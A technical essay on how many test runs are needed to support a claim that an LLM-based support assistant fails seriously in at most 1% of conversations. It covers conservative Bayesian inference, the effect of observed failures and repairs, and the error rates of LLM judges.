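In terms of odds, the company starts at *t* to 1 − *t*, and each clean run multiplies its odds by (1 − *e*)/(1 − *b*). With *e* = 0.5%, that factor is 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005. The target of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If *t* is 50%, the runs have to supply all of this, and it takes 585 of them. If *t* is 90%, the company starts at 9 to 1 and needs 149 runs, whereas with a *t* of 10% it starts at 1 to 9 and needs 1,021. The counts for other values of *e* follow in the same way:

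| Prior confidence *t* | *e* = 0.1% | *e* = 0.5% | *e* = 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 569 | 1,021 | 5,093 |
| 50% | 326 | 585 | 2,917 |
| 90% | 83 | 149 | 741 |

The frequentist count of 299 falls in the middle of this table, and only fairly strong prior beliefs reduce the required number of runs below it. If the company makes 299 clean runs and *e* is 0.5%, its worst-case confidence is 33% when *t* is 10%, 82% when *t* is 50%, and 98% when *t* is 90%.

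The counts in the bottom row are small because most of the final confidence comes from prior belief. A company that is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.5% is already at least 90% confident that it is at most 1%, and the 149 clean runs add five percentage points. The company must therefore be able to defend its prior belief independently of the runs.

The gap between *e* and *b* matters as much as the strength of the belief. As *e* approaches *b*, a clean record provides less evidence for distinguishing the two points of the worst prior, and it provides none when *e* equals *b*. The assessor in the opening example had 1% confidence in the bound of 0.0001 itself. If she states no other belief, her worst-case confidence in that bound is still 1% after 6,831 clean runs. If *b* is below *e*, the worst-case confidence is zero, because all of the belief *t* may lie between the two.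 Confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.5% therefore cannot alone support a claim that it is at most 0.4%, however many clean runs follow.

Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and a study by the RAND Corporation had calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues supposed that the manufacturer had been aiming for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The fleet then needs 69 million miles without a death if the manufacturer is 90% confident before road testing that it has achieved this rate, and 476 million if it is only 10% confident. The formula above reproduces both numbers.

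The 90% is an illustration, and Zhao and colleagues do not say that any manufacturer has justified it. They do say that a manufacturer could justify it with a relatively simple safety system that can stop the car, does not depend on machine learning, and can be verified by conventional methods. The belief would then not have to rest on evidence about the learned driving software alone.

### What "prior-free" can mean

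Running CBI without a partial prior allows every prior, so clean runs can't raise the worst-case confidence in the 1% claim above zero. One allowed prior puts all its probability on the assistant failing in 2% of conversations, and no number of clean runs can change that. By the same reasoning, the best-case confidence stays at 100%. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) states the general result that an assessor who doesn't restrict the set of priors can't learn anything from any data set.

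To get a useful worst case, the company has to do more than exclude such dogmatic priors; it has to give a number for *t*, its belief in low failure rates. If it requires only that *t* be greater than zero, then for any number of clean runs there is a *t* so small that the formula still gives a confidence near zero.

That paper also describes a compromise due to Walley. The assessor chooses one full prior but gives it slightly less than her whole belief, and the rest is placed wherever it most weakens the claim. This is a good way to find out how much a convenient prior contributes. With a uniform prior, the company reaches 95% confidence in its 1% bound after 298 clean runs. If it leaves just 5% of its belief free, the worst prior puts that 5% immediately above the bound, and the same 298 runs give only about 53% confidence. The company then needs 648 clean runs in total to reach 95% again.

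The frequentist bound uses no prior, but its 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that the claim is true. For the same 299 clean runs, the worst-case confidence in the claim is only 33%. Martin and Liu (2012), in *Inferential models*, call posterior inference without priors an important but so far elusive goal, and judge earlier attempts, including default priors like the uniform one, not completely satisfactory. Their framework produces measures of belief with a guaranteed long-run error rate. A company that publishes a "prior-free" confidence should therefore say whether it means an error rate of the test or a probability that the claim is true.

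### A different worst case for each question

Bishop and colleagues warn that changing the measure usually changes which prior is the conservative one. It is easy to reuse a prior by mistake, because the phrase "the worst-case prior" suggests that an assessor could calculate it once and use it for every measure.

Suppose the company has 50% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.5% and has seen 100 clean runs. If it asks how likely the next conversation is to fail, the worst prior puts the other 50% at a pfd of about 1.8%, and the answer is at most 0.78%. If it asks how likely the pfd is to be at most 1%, the worst prior puts the other 50% just above 1%, and the answer is at least 62%. Swapping the priors makes both answers too optimistic. The first prior would give a 78% probability that the pfd is at most 1%, and the second would give only a 0.69% chance that the next conversation fails.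 Zhao and colleagues plot both kinds of misuse for their vehicle example.

The original paper appears to make the same mistake. Bishop and colleagues use the prior that is worst for the average pfd to calculate what they call a conservative probability that the software is fault-free. For an expert who starts out 50% confident that the software is fault-free and 95% confident that its pfd is at most 0.0005, they report 64% after 1,000 clean demands. But her beliefs are also consistent with a prior in which the software, if not fault-free, very probably has a pfd too small for 1,000 demands to reveal. Under that prior, the probability of fault-freeness rises only to 51%. Two years later, Strigini and Povyakalo warned against taking a probability of fault-freeness from a prior chosen for another purpose.

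### Objections

Many people find these numbers too pessimistic when they first see them. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a uniform prior and 4,602 clean demands give the reactor software a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to the pfd being below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. With only that information, the same 99% chance requires 46,861 clean demands.

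Their general reply to the charge of excessive pessimism is that CBI can be only as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow. In this case the three facts help very little, because they put the probability of a pfd below 1 in 10,000 at only 1 in 10,000. The other 42,000 or so demands measure how much the exact shape of the uniform prior contributed. If the assessor believes in that shape, she may use it. Salako and Muhammad show that CBI approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer as she specifies more of her prior.

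Adding one more belief can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the company is 50% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.5% and can also defend 80% confidence that it is at most 1%, the bound itself. At most 20% of its belief can then lie above the bound, and the number needed for 95% confidence falls from 585 to 387. The 69-million-mile example shows that CBI is not always the more demanding method. Still, when testing is expensive, CBI's pessimism may lead a company to keep a good assistant out of service because nobody thought to write down another belief.

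A second objection is that no sane assessor believes the assistant fails in either exactly 0.5% or just over 1% of conversations, with everything in between impossible. Salako and Muhammad agree, but answer that the assessor's beliefs are in the partial prior, and that the two-point prior is only an interpretation of the evidence that those beliefs do not rule out. Banning two-point priors would not help much, because a smooth prior with one narrow hump just below 0.5% and another just above 1% fits the same stated beliefs and gives practically the same confidence.

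One can avoid the humps by allowing only priors of a certain shape. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do this for LLMs by taking a standard family of smooth distributions, letting its parameters vary within intervals, and reporting the resulting range of posteriors. The results are less extreme than those from a search through all priors, but the choice of family is an additional assumption. Zhao and colleagues object to such families because they require more detail than assessors can usually justify. An assessor who finds the humps absurd can instead add what she believes to the partial prior, for example that there is at most a 10% chance of a pfd between 1% and 1.5%.

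The most serious objection is that *t* and *e* are hard to justify for an LLM. Zhao and colleagues would, out of prudence, set *t* somewhat below the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be good enough. But LLM-based assistants have short histories, and a new model may behave unlike the last one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that LLMs have no specification, so people often define their failures informally. Another company's figure of 0.5% may therefore be based on quite different events. Expert judgement is a poor substitute. Strigini and Povyakalo note that the people known to judge probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, make predictions daily and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who assesses a few assistants a year, and rarely learns their true failure rates, has no such training. Salako and Muhammad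 list how best to obtain partial priors from varied evidence as an open problem.

The company doesn't need exact values for *t* and *e*, because rounding *t* down or *e* up can only lower the worst-case confidence. It can also start from the claim and calculate how much prior confidence it requires. After 299 clean runs, the 1% claim reaches 95% confidence only if the company was already at least 81% confident that the failure rate was at most 0.5%, or at least 56% confident that it was at most 0.1%. A regulator or customer may find it easier to judge whether 81% is reasonable than to propose a number. The company must not count the evidence for *t* twice, so if *t* is based on a pilot of 200 simulated conversations, those 200 can't also be among the 585.

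When runs are cheap, the exact value of *t* matters less than the objection implies, because the number of clean runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds against the belief. Someone who sees only a 1% chance that the failure rate is 0.5% or lower would still reach 95% confidence that it is 1% or lower after 1,497 clean runs, which cost about $150 at ten cents each. A value of *e* close to 1% is harder to make up for with more runs. A company that is 50% confident that the rate is 0.9% or lower, but has no confidence in any lower figure, needs 2,917 clean runs, and an assistant that really fails in 0.9% of conversations would almost certainly fail at least once in that many.

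## What observed failures do to the required number of runs

Most tests of LLM-based systems reveal some failures. An assistant that fails seriously in 0.5% of conversations, half the claimed limit of 1%, still has a 95% chance of at least one serious failure in 585 runs. Earlier versions of conservative Bayesian inference covered only records without failures, because they were meant for systems such as reactor protection, where any failure is serious. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records with failures because self-driving cars had already been involved in fatal crashes.

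### Planning for a few failures

The frequentist calculation needs only a small change. If the company decides in advance to accept up to *r* failures in *n* runs, an assistant whose pfd is exactly *b* passes with probability

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{n}{i}\,b^i(1-b)^{n-i}.$$

The company needs the smallest *n* that brings this down to 5%. For the 1% claim, that gives:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that an assistant with a pfd of 0.5% passes |
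|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |

Allowing one failure adds 174 runs to the test, and allowing a second adds another 155. Each further failure adds fewer runs, slowly approaching 100, the average number of runs per failure for an assistant at the limit. A bad assistant is no more likely to pass the longer tests, but a good one is much more likely to.

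The company has to choose its row before it starts, because extending the test after a failure lowers the confidence. If the company extends the test twice, from 299 runs to 473 and then to 628, an assistant with a pfd of exactly 1% passes about 9% of the time, instead of the 5% it would with a row fixed in advance.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a method that lets teams watch the results and stop when they look good. It tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets on every run that the system is better than the limit. The odds are set so that the gambler gains nothing on average if the system is at the limit or worse. In that case, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so the team may stop as soon as it does and conclude that the system is better than the limit. In 8,000 simulated series of 500 tasks, with a success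 rate exactly at the limit of 80%, at most 4.7% of the series wrongly reached 20 units for each of the six bet sizes tried.

For the 1% claim, a gambler who loses half their wealth at each failure gains about 0.5% on each clean run. With no failures, their wealth grows from 1 to 20 in 595 runs, and each failure adds about 139 runs. With this bet size, being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the number of clean runs required.

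A Bayesian posterior does not depend on the stopping rule, so a Bayesian tester can also decide when to stop as the results come in. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, applies this to LLM evaluations by stopping when the interval around an estimated score is narrow enough. In nine experiments, this saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials and hardly changed the scores. Those experiments' settings would not suit a claim about rare failures, because they accept an interval five percentage points wide, which is five times our limit. The software does use a more cautious stopping rule when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, to avoid missing a rare success. A company worried about rare failures would have to score failures as the event of interest and require a much narrower interval.

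### How one failure can reduce worst-case confidence to zero

Suppose the company's only prior statement is that it is 50% confident the pfd is at most 0.5%. It then needs 585 failure-free runs to reach 95% worst-case confidence in the 1% claim. If one run fails, no number of further failure-free runs will get it to 95%.

The chance of seeing one failure in *n* runs is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is zero when *p* is zero, rises to a peak at *p* = 1/*n*, and then falls. For a clean record, the worst prior puts the favourable 50% at a pfd of 0.5%, the favourable value at which a clean record is least likely. After a failure, the worst prior instead puts that 50% at a pfd of exactly zero. The failure rules out a pfd of zero, so all the remaining belief is above 1%, and the worst-case confidence in the claim is zero.

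Nobody believes that an LLM-based assistant is perfect, but the statement "at most 0.5%" allows a failure rate of zero. The assessor can rule out zero by setting a floor, a value that the failure rate is certainly not below. Zhao and colleagues use a floor of one death per 10¹⁵ miles for self-driving cars, since a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect. A support company might justify a floor by arguing that its policy documents contain mistakes, which the assistant will sometimes repeat.

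Suppose the company is certain that the pfd is at least 0.1%. The favourable belief now lies between 0.1% and 0.5%. Because the chance of the record rises to a single peak and then falls, it is lowest at one end of that range, so we only need to check the two ends. The unfavourable belief sits just above 1%, as before. If the favourable belief is at *e* = 0.5%, the odds in favour of the claim after one failure in *n* runs are

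$$\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{e}{b}\cdot\left(\frac{1-e}{1-b}\right)^{n-1} = 1\cdot 0.5\cdot\left(\frac{0.995}{0.99}\right)^{n-1}.$$

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19, so the last factor must reach 38. This takes ln 38 / ln(0.995/0.99) = 722.06 clean runs, which rounds up to 723, or 724 runs including the failed one. If the favourable belief is at 0.1% instead, the same calculation gives 581 runs. The company does not know which end of the range is right, so it needs the larger number, and one failure raises the requirement from 585 runs to 724.

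The floor can be very low. Lowering it from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the total from 724 runs to 760. A floor of 0.001% gives 983, and a floor of one in a million gives 1,211. However, the company must be certain that the pfd is not below the floor. If it instead thinks there is up to a 10% chance that the pfd is below 0.1%, the worst prior puts that 10% at zero, which the failure rules out. The other 40% of favourable belief remains, and the company needs 768 runs. An assessor who can't defend a floor can therefore add a third interval by stating how much of her belief might lie below some low rate.

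Even with a very low floor, a failure can greatly increase the amount of testing needed when the target is also very low. Zhao and colleagues consider a manufacturer that is 90% confident that its cars cause at most 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. To claim at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles with 95% confidence, it would need about 186 million miles without a death, by the formula for clean records. After one death, it would need 3.88 billion miles. The worst-case prior behind that figure puts the 90% probability at the floor of one death per 10¹⁵ miles, a rate at which a death would be extremely unlikely. If the prior put that probability at the manufacturer's goal instead, 1.09 billion miles would be enough.

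### Several failures

In the support example, further failures also move the favourable belief from a pfd of 0.5% to the floor of 0.1%. A failure is half as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, so it halves the odds of 0.5% against 1%, and about 138 clean runs offset it. At 0.1%, a failure is a tenth as likely as at 1%, and offsetting it takes about 254 clean runs. The belief at 0.5% determines the requirement for one or two failures, which is 724 runs after one failure and 862 after two. With three failures, the belief at 0.1% determines the requirement, which rises to 1,092 runs.

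If more than about 0.39% of runs fail, a longer test lowers the worst-case confidence, because the record is then more likely under a pfd of 1% than under a pfd of 0.1%. An assistant with a true pfd of 0.45% meets the claim and is consistent with the company's stated belief, but the worst-case confidence in the claim would fall toward zero as testing continued.

The company can fix this by stating more precisely where its favourable belief lies. If it can put 25% of its belief on a pfd between 0.1% and 0.3% and another 25% on a pfd between 0.3% and 0.5%, the threshold rises from 0.39% to 0.58%. The assistant with a pfd of 0.45% can then pass, given enough runs. A company that expects failures should work out these more precise statements before testing, because people will suspect that statements made afterwards were chosen to fit the results.

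### The general solution

Salako and Muhammad solve a more general problem. The assessor divides the possible values of the pfd into intervals and states a probability for each. After *r* failures and *k* successes, she wants the lowest probability that the next *m* demands will all succeed.

As in the earlier problems, the worst prior puts each interval's probability on one point. Moving a point to a higher pfd makes future failures more likely, but it also changes the likelihood of the observed results. Salako and Muhammad prove that nearly all the points sit at the ends of their intervals, and that at most one sits inside, at a pfd above the observed failure rate. If there has been a failure, the lowest interval's point is always at a pfd of zero. A system with that pfd could not have failed, so the posterior gives this point no probability.

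The locations depend on the answer and the answer depends on the locations, so the calculation goes round in a loop:

1. Guess the worst-case probability of success, φ.
2. In each interval, put the probability $p_i$ at the point *x* that makes $p_i\,x^r(1-x)^k\,[(1-x)^m-\varphi]$ as small as possible.
3. Work out the probability of success that these points give, and use it as the next guess.

The bracket in the second step is negative wherever the chance of *m* successes is below the guess. If the terms sum to less than zero, some allowed prior gives a worse answer than the guess. The loop stops when the smallest possible sum is zero. It converged quickly in every case Salako and Muhammad checked.

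They also add failures to the reactor example of Littlewood and Wright, where the aim is a 99% chance (99.01%, to be exact) of surviving the next 46 demands. The partial prior again takes the probabilities of three intervals from the uniform prior. The first interval always ends at one in a million, and the second ends at the boundary named at the top of each column:

| Failures | Uniform prior | Boundary 1 in 10,000 | Boundary 1 in 50,000 | Boundary 1 in 100,000 |
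|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 39,294 | 40,440 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 | 59,357 | 62,567 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 | 82,957 | 86,230 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 | 252,964 | 256,362 |

The figure of 52,320 appears to be a mistake. It comes from placing the middle interval's probability mass at a failure rate of 1 in a million. The partial prior also allows that mass to sit at 1 in 10,000, which lowers the chance of surviving the next 46 demands to about 98.9%. The correct figure is about 61,140.

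The gap between the uniform prior and the conservative results comes from the top interval, which holds 99.99% of the belief when the boundary is 1 in 10,000. Under the uniform prior, failure-free demands quickly remove most of this belief. In the worst-case prior that produces the 46,861 figure, all of it is at a pfd of about 0.00024. A system with that pfd is only slightly worse than the requirement allows and has a 33% chance of completing 4,602 demands without a failure.

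Each failure also raises the required number of demands more under the conservative priors than under the uniform prior. Under the uniform prior, each failure adds about 4,600 demands, but under the conservative prior with the boundary at 1 in 10,000, the ninth adds about 24,500. The middle interval's probability is then concentrated at a failure probability of one in a million, which would make even a single failure very surprising.

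As the boundary is lowered, the number of runs required with no failures falls from 46,861 to 39,294 and then rises to 40,440. With the corrected figure, there is a similar dip after one failure. A lower boundary means that the belief in the middle interval is about a better system, but it also leaves less belief there. An assessor who can defend all three boundaries can use them together. Each extra statement rules out some priors, so the combined requirement can't exceed the smallest of the three.

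### When no number of successes is enough

With only two intervals, one failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero. The worst-case prior puts all of the lower interval's belief at a pfd of zero, which the failure rules out. It can put the upper interval's belief arbitrarily close to a pfd of 1. The observed successes are extremely improbable at such a pfd, but no belief remains at any lower value.

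With three intervals, the worst-case probability no longer falls to zero after a failure, but it is still limited. Suppose the company states probabilities for a pfd up to 0.1%, between 0.1% and 0.5%, and above 0.5%, and wants to predict whether the next 100 conversations will all be free of serious failures. In the worst case, one failure eliminates the probability assigned to the lowest interval, and the remaining probability can lie at pfds of 0.5% or higher. However many successes follow, the worst-case probability of 100 conversations without a serious failure cannot exceed 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. Without the failure, it could have approached 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%. If the company needs 80%, it cannot support the claim after one failure unless it can justify a belief about another boundary below 0.5%.

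### Counting after a repair

The analysis so far covers a system that stays the same after a failure. In practice, the company will want to fix the cause, and the reactor's owner would have had to. The proposal for the reactor was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test, with no credit for earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright show that this seemingly strict rule is too lenient when the failure came early.

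The count includes both the failure and the successes before it. Under a uniform prior, 99% confidence in a probability of failure on demand of at most 1 in 1,000 takes 4,602 demands with no failures, or 6,635 with one. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired software has to handle another 5,635 without failing. That number is 6,634 if the failure comes on the first demand and 2,033 if it comes on demand 4,602.

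For the company's 1% claim at 95%, the uniform prior requires 298 runs with no failures, or 472 runs with one failure. If the system fails on run 120, the company needs 352 more runs without a failure, which is more than the 298 it would need if it started over. If the system fails on run 250, the company needs 222 more.

The penalty is larger when the aim is to predict failure-free use. In the reactor example, a 99% probability of surviving the next 46 demands requires 9,229 test demands after one failure, so even a failure on the last demand of the first test leads to a longer second test. Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next demand fails is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *r* failures in *n* demands. The first failure doubles the numerator, so the number of demands has to roughly double to keep that chance the same. Littlewood and Wright see a further advantage in such requirements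 because a failure always makes the next test harder.

Their rule gives no credit for the repair. They argue that nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the pfd, and Adams's data suggest it may have been very little. They admit that the rule is not conservative in another respect, because the repair could introduce a new fault that makes the system much worse, whereas their model assumes that the pfd stays the same throughout.

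That assumption is harder to defend for an LLM. A corrected policy document mainly affects conversations that retrieve it, whereas a new line in the system prompt enters every conversation, and fine-tuning changes the weights that produce every answer. Either change could fix the assistant's handling of billing disputes but make it worse at invoice questions it used to handle well. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that a trend of improving reliability in self-driving cars does not mean that every update is an improvement, especially when a system relies heavily on machine learning. Anyone forecasting from the trend won't detect a bad update until the next failure.

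It is also harder to tell whether the repair worked. Littlewood and Wright expect ordinary regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after a change, to catch a fix that did nothing. But if the assistant failed on a request in 10% of attempts, a single retry would succeed 90% of the time even without a repair. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that request is now at most 10%, an evaluator needs 29 retries with no failures.

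For a change that could affect every conversation, a cautious company can keep counting the old failures and drop the old successes. How much the old successes are still worth depends on how similar the versions are. After one failure, the company then needs 471 clean runs on the new version under the uniform prior, no matter when in the first test the failure occurred. That is enough if the repair changed nothing, and more than enough if the company treats the new version as a completely new system. Under the conservative prior with the 0.1% floor, it needs 723.

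The required number of clean runs grows with every attempt. A team on its sixth prompt, after one failure with each of the first five, would need 1,043 clean runs under the uniform prior. The team can avoid most of this increase by looking for faults with separate debug tests before the formal test begins, so the requirement is less harsh than it may seem on a team that is improving its product.

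## How errors by the judge change the required number of runs

The counts so far assume that the judge flags every serious failure and no acceptable conversations, but real judges miss some failures and raise some false alarms. Missed failures make the assistant look better than it is, and false alarms make it look worse. The judge's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of serious failures that it flags. Its specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it passes, and its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of acceptable conversations that it flags.

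### Missed failures

Suppose the judge raises no false alarms. It then flags a run only if the assistant fails and the judge notices, which happens with probability *s* × pfd. A clean record puts a bound on that product, so the company needs

$$(1-s\,b)^n \le 0.05.$$

With a sensitivity of 80%, the required number of runs rises from 299 to 373. A company that stops at 299 has only 91% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. Dividing the original number of runs by the sensitivity *s* gives nearly the right answer, so a judge that catches half of the failures doubles the requirement to 598.

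Conservative Bayesian inference needs a similar correction. The company that was 50% confident in a pfd of at most 0.5% needed 585 clean runs, but it needs 732 if the judge catches exactly 80% of failures. If the company knows only that the judge catches at least 80%, it needs 976, because the worst case combines a good assistant whose failures the judge would always catch with a bad one whose failures the judge catches 80% of the time.

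If the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 50%, clean runs stop helping. A judge that catches every failure would flag 0.5% of conversations for an assistant that fails in 0.5% of them. A judge that catches half the failures would flag the same share for an assistant that fails in 1%, so a clean record is equally likely in both cases.

### False alarms

With false alarms, the share of runs that the judge flags is

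$$r = s\cdot\text{pfd} + f\,(1-\text{pfd}).$$

If the judge has a false-alarm rate of 1%, even a flawless assistant has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 runs without a flag. For stricter claims, false alarms far outnumber real failures. If an assistant fails in 0.1% of conversations and the judge's sensitivity is 80%, the judge flags 1.08% of conversations, and about 93% of those flags are false. For a flawless assistant, it flags 1.00%. Telling these two rates apart takes about 46,000 runs if a flawless assistant is to have even a 50% chance of passing, and that assumes the company knows the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate exactly. With a perfect judge, 2,995 clean runs would be enough.

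The simplest remedy is to have people re-read every flagged conversation and count only the failures they confirm. The 0.1% claim then requires 3,744 runs without a confirmed failure, and the reviewers have about 40 conversations to read. The value of *s* must now be the combined sensitivity of the judge and the reviewers. If the judge's sensitivity is 80% and reviewers wrongly dismiss one real failure in ten, the combined sensitivity is 72%.

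### Correcting the observed rate

If nobody re-reads the flags, the company can still solve the equation above for the pfd:

$$\text{pfd} = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. (They use "sensitivity" for the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, so their two terms are the reverse of those used here.) The company has to estimate *s* and *f* from an audit, a set of conversations for which people have established the truth. The variance of the corrected estimate then has three parts:

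$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\text{pfd})^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_{\text{ok}}} + \text{pfd}^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_{\text{fail}}}\right],$$

where *n* is the number of runs, and the audit contains $m_{\text{ok}}$ acceptable conversations and $m_{\text{fail}}$ failures.

Suppose the judge flags 70 of 5,000 test conversations, or 1.4%. In the audit, it flags 80 of 100 known failures and 5 of 500 acceptable conversations. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is (1.4% − 1%)/(80% − 1%), or 0.51%. If the audited rates of 80% and 1% were exact, the 95% upper bound would be 0.85%, and the company could make its 1% claim. Including the audit's uncertainty raises the bound to 1.5%, and unlimited further runs would lower it only to 1.4%.

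Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from only five false alarms. Uncertainty about *s* contributes almost nothing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule for a related estimator. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate distorts the result about 200 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity.

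Even the 1.5% is optimistic, because the formula relies on a normal approximation that works badly for such small counts. Combining an exact interval for each of the three rates gives a bound of about 2.2%.

Re-reading the flags works much better here. If reviewers confirm 20 of the 70 flags, the bound is 0.87%, even with exact intervals and an allowance for the uncertainty about *s*. This method also doesn't need the 500 acceptable conversations in the audit.

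The uncertainty about *s* matters more for a failure-free test. The audit of 100 failures shows that *s* is at least 70.8%, with a 2.5% risk of error. If the company allows another 2.5% risk of error for the runs, it needs 520 runs without a confirmed failure, compared with 373 if it knew that *s* was 80%. With an audit of 20 failures, of which the judge caught 16, it needs 653 runs.

Small audits of the judge can also mislead badly. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) adjust a test's pass mark for the judge's estimated error rates. In their example, two audits of 25 tweets each, with the same judge and the same tested classifier, put the judge's false-alarm rate at 53% and 0%. After the first audit, the classifier passed the test even though it was wrong 41% of the time and the limit was 30%, because the inflated false-alarm rate meant that real errors were treated as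 false alarms. Feng and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate what can go wrong, and their method is designed to keep such false passes to about 5%.

### Measured error rates of LLM judges

A judge with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate would be good by the standards of recent measurements. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested two LLMs as judges of answers to exam-style questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each judge saw the tested model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct answer. In each cell below, the first figure is for answers by Gemma 3 12B and the second is for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B.

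| Subject | Judge | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 51%, 57% | 11%, 5% |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 76%, 75% | 12%, 8% |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 35%, 40% | 25%, 1% |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 44%, 55% | 25%, 3% |
| Law | Mistral Large | 28%, 34% | 14%, 16% |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 62%, 64% | 23%, 15% |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 64%, 80% | 30%, 35% |
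| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 89%, 92% | 53%, 49% |

A sensitivity of 28% would raise the required number of runs from 299 to about 1,070. In engineering, the judge that caught the most wrong answers also rejected about half of the correct ones. These rates show why a company has to measure its own judge, but they don't carry over to billing conversations, where judging may be easier with the right policy document. Stronger judges will probably do better too.

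The judge's error rates also have to be measured on the assistant being evaluated, because they can differ between models. In biology, Mistral Large, acting as the judge, rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected Gemma's score with error rates measured on Qwen, the estimate of Gemma's failure rate was 76%, while the true rate was 23%. PPI++, an alternative method, gave 19%. It starts from the failure rate in a human-labelled sample of the model's own answers and uses the judge only to refine that estimate. A poor judge therefore distorts the result less, but the method requires new human labels for every new model.

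Lee and colleagues tested their correction on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and audited a random 10% of the comparisons, repeating this 100 times for each of six models. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the repetitions. But the intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is acceptable for a win rate near one half but too wide to support a claim about a rate near 1%.

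Correcting the scores can make them less accurate when the judge is already good. With the stronger GPT-4.1 as judge, the uncorrected scores ranked the six models correctly in 86% of repetitions, but the corrected scores did so in only 46%, because the audit added more noise than the correction removed in bias. With 40% of the comparisons audited, the corrected scores did better than the uncorrected ones, at 75% against 61%.

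Shen and colleagues reduce this noise by using the audit to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then finding the failure rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. In their experiments, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The method introduces a small bias, which may be acceptable in a best estimate. But a reliability claim needs an upper bound, and a bias towards low failure rates would make that bound too low.

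Lee and colleagues compared having people judge the test runs themselves with using the same number of human labels alongside an LLM judge. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven LLM judges they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

When failures are rare, a judge must be more accurate to improve on human labels alone. Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which a judge with unlimited runs and a randomly drawn audit does so. For the 1% claim and a true failure rate of 0.5%, a judge with 90% sensitivity needs a false-alarm rate below about 0.2%. A judge with 80% sensitivity narrowly fails the condition even with no false alarms. The condition applies when nobody re-reads the flagged runs, which is another reason to re-read them.

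### Failures the judge never detects

A judge with a sensitivity of 80% may catch any given failure four times in five, or it may always catch four kinds of failure and never catch a fifth. If all of the assistant's failures are of the fifth kind, the judge will record none of them, however many runs the company makes.

Suppose a retrieved passage states last year's late fee, the assistant quotes it, and the judge checks the answer against the same passage. The judge will approve the answer every time. If the company can show by other means that failures the judge can't detect occur in at most 0.3% of conversations, its bound on the pfd cannot fall below 0.3%. To claim a pfd of at most 1%, it has to show that all other failures stay below 0.7%, which takes 427 clean runs with an otherwise perfect judge. If the limit on undetectable failures is 0.9%, it takes 2,995 runs, and if the company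 can't establish a limit, no number of runs is enough.

This problem is older than LLMs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) notes that large automated tests need an automated judge, and that building all of a program's requirements into that judge can be difficult. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* lists a judge that misses true failures among the pessimistic explanations for a test record with no observed failures, and requires additional evidence to rule out these explanations.

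LLM judges add the risk that the judge and the assistant make the same mistake, particularly if they are the same model or had similar training. For example, both may misunderstand how to split a monthly charge when a contract changes mid-month. A second judge helps only if it catches failures that the first one misses. Two judges that each independently catch 80% of failures together catch 96%, which reduces the required number of runs from 373 to 311. If both miss the same failures, the number stays at 373. Zhao points out that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share.

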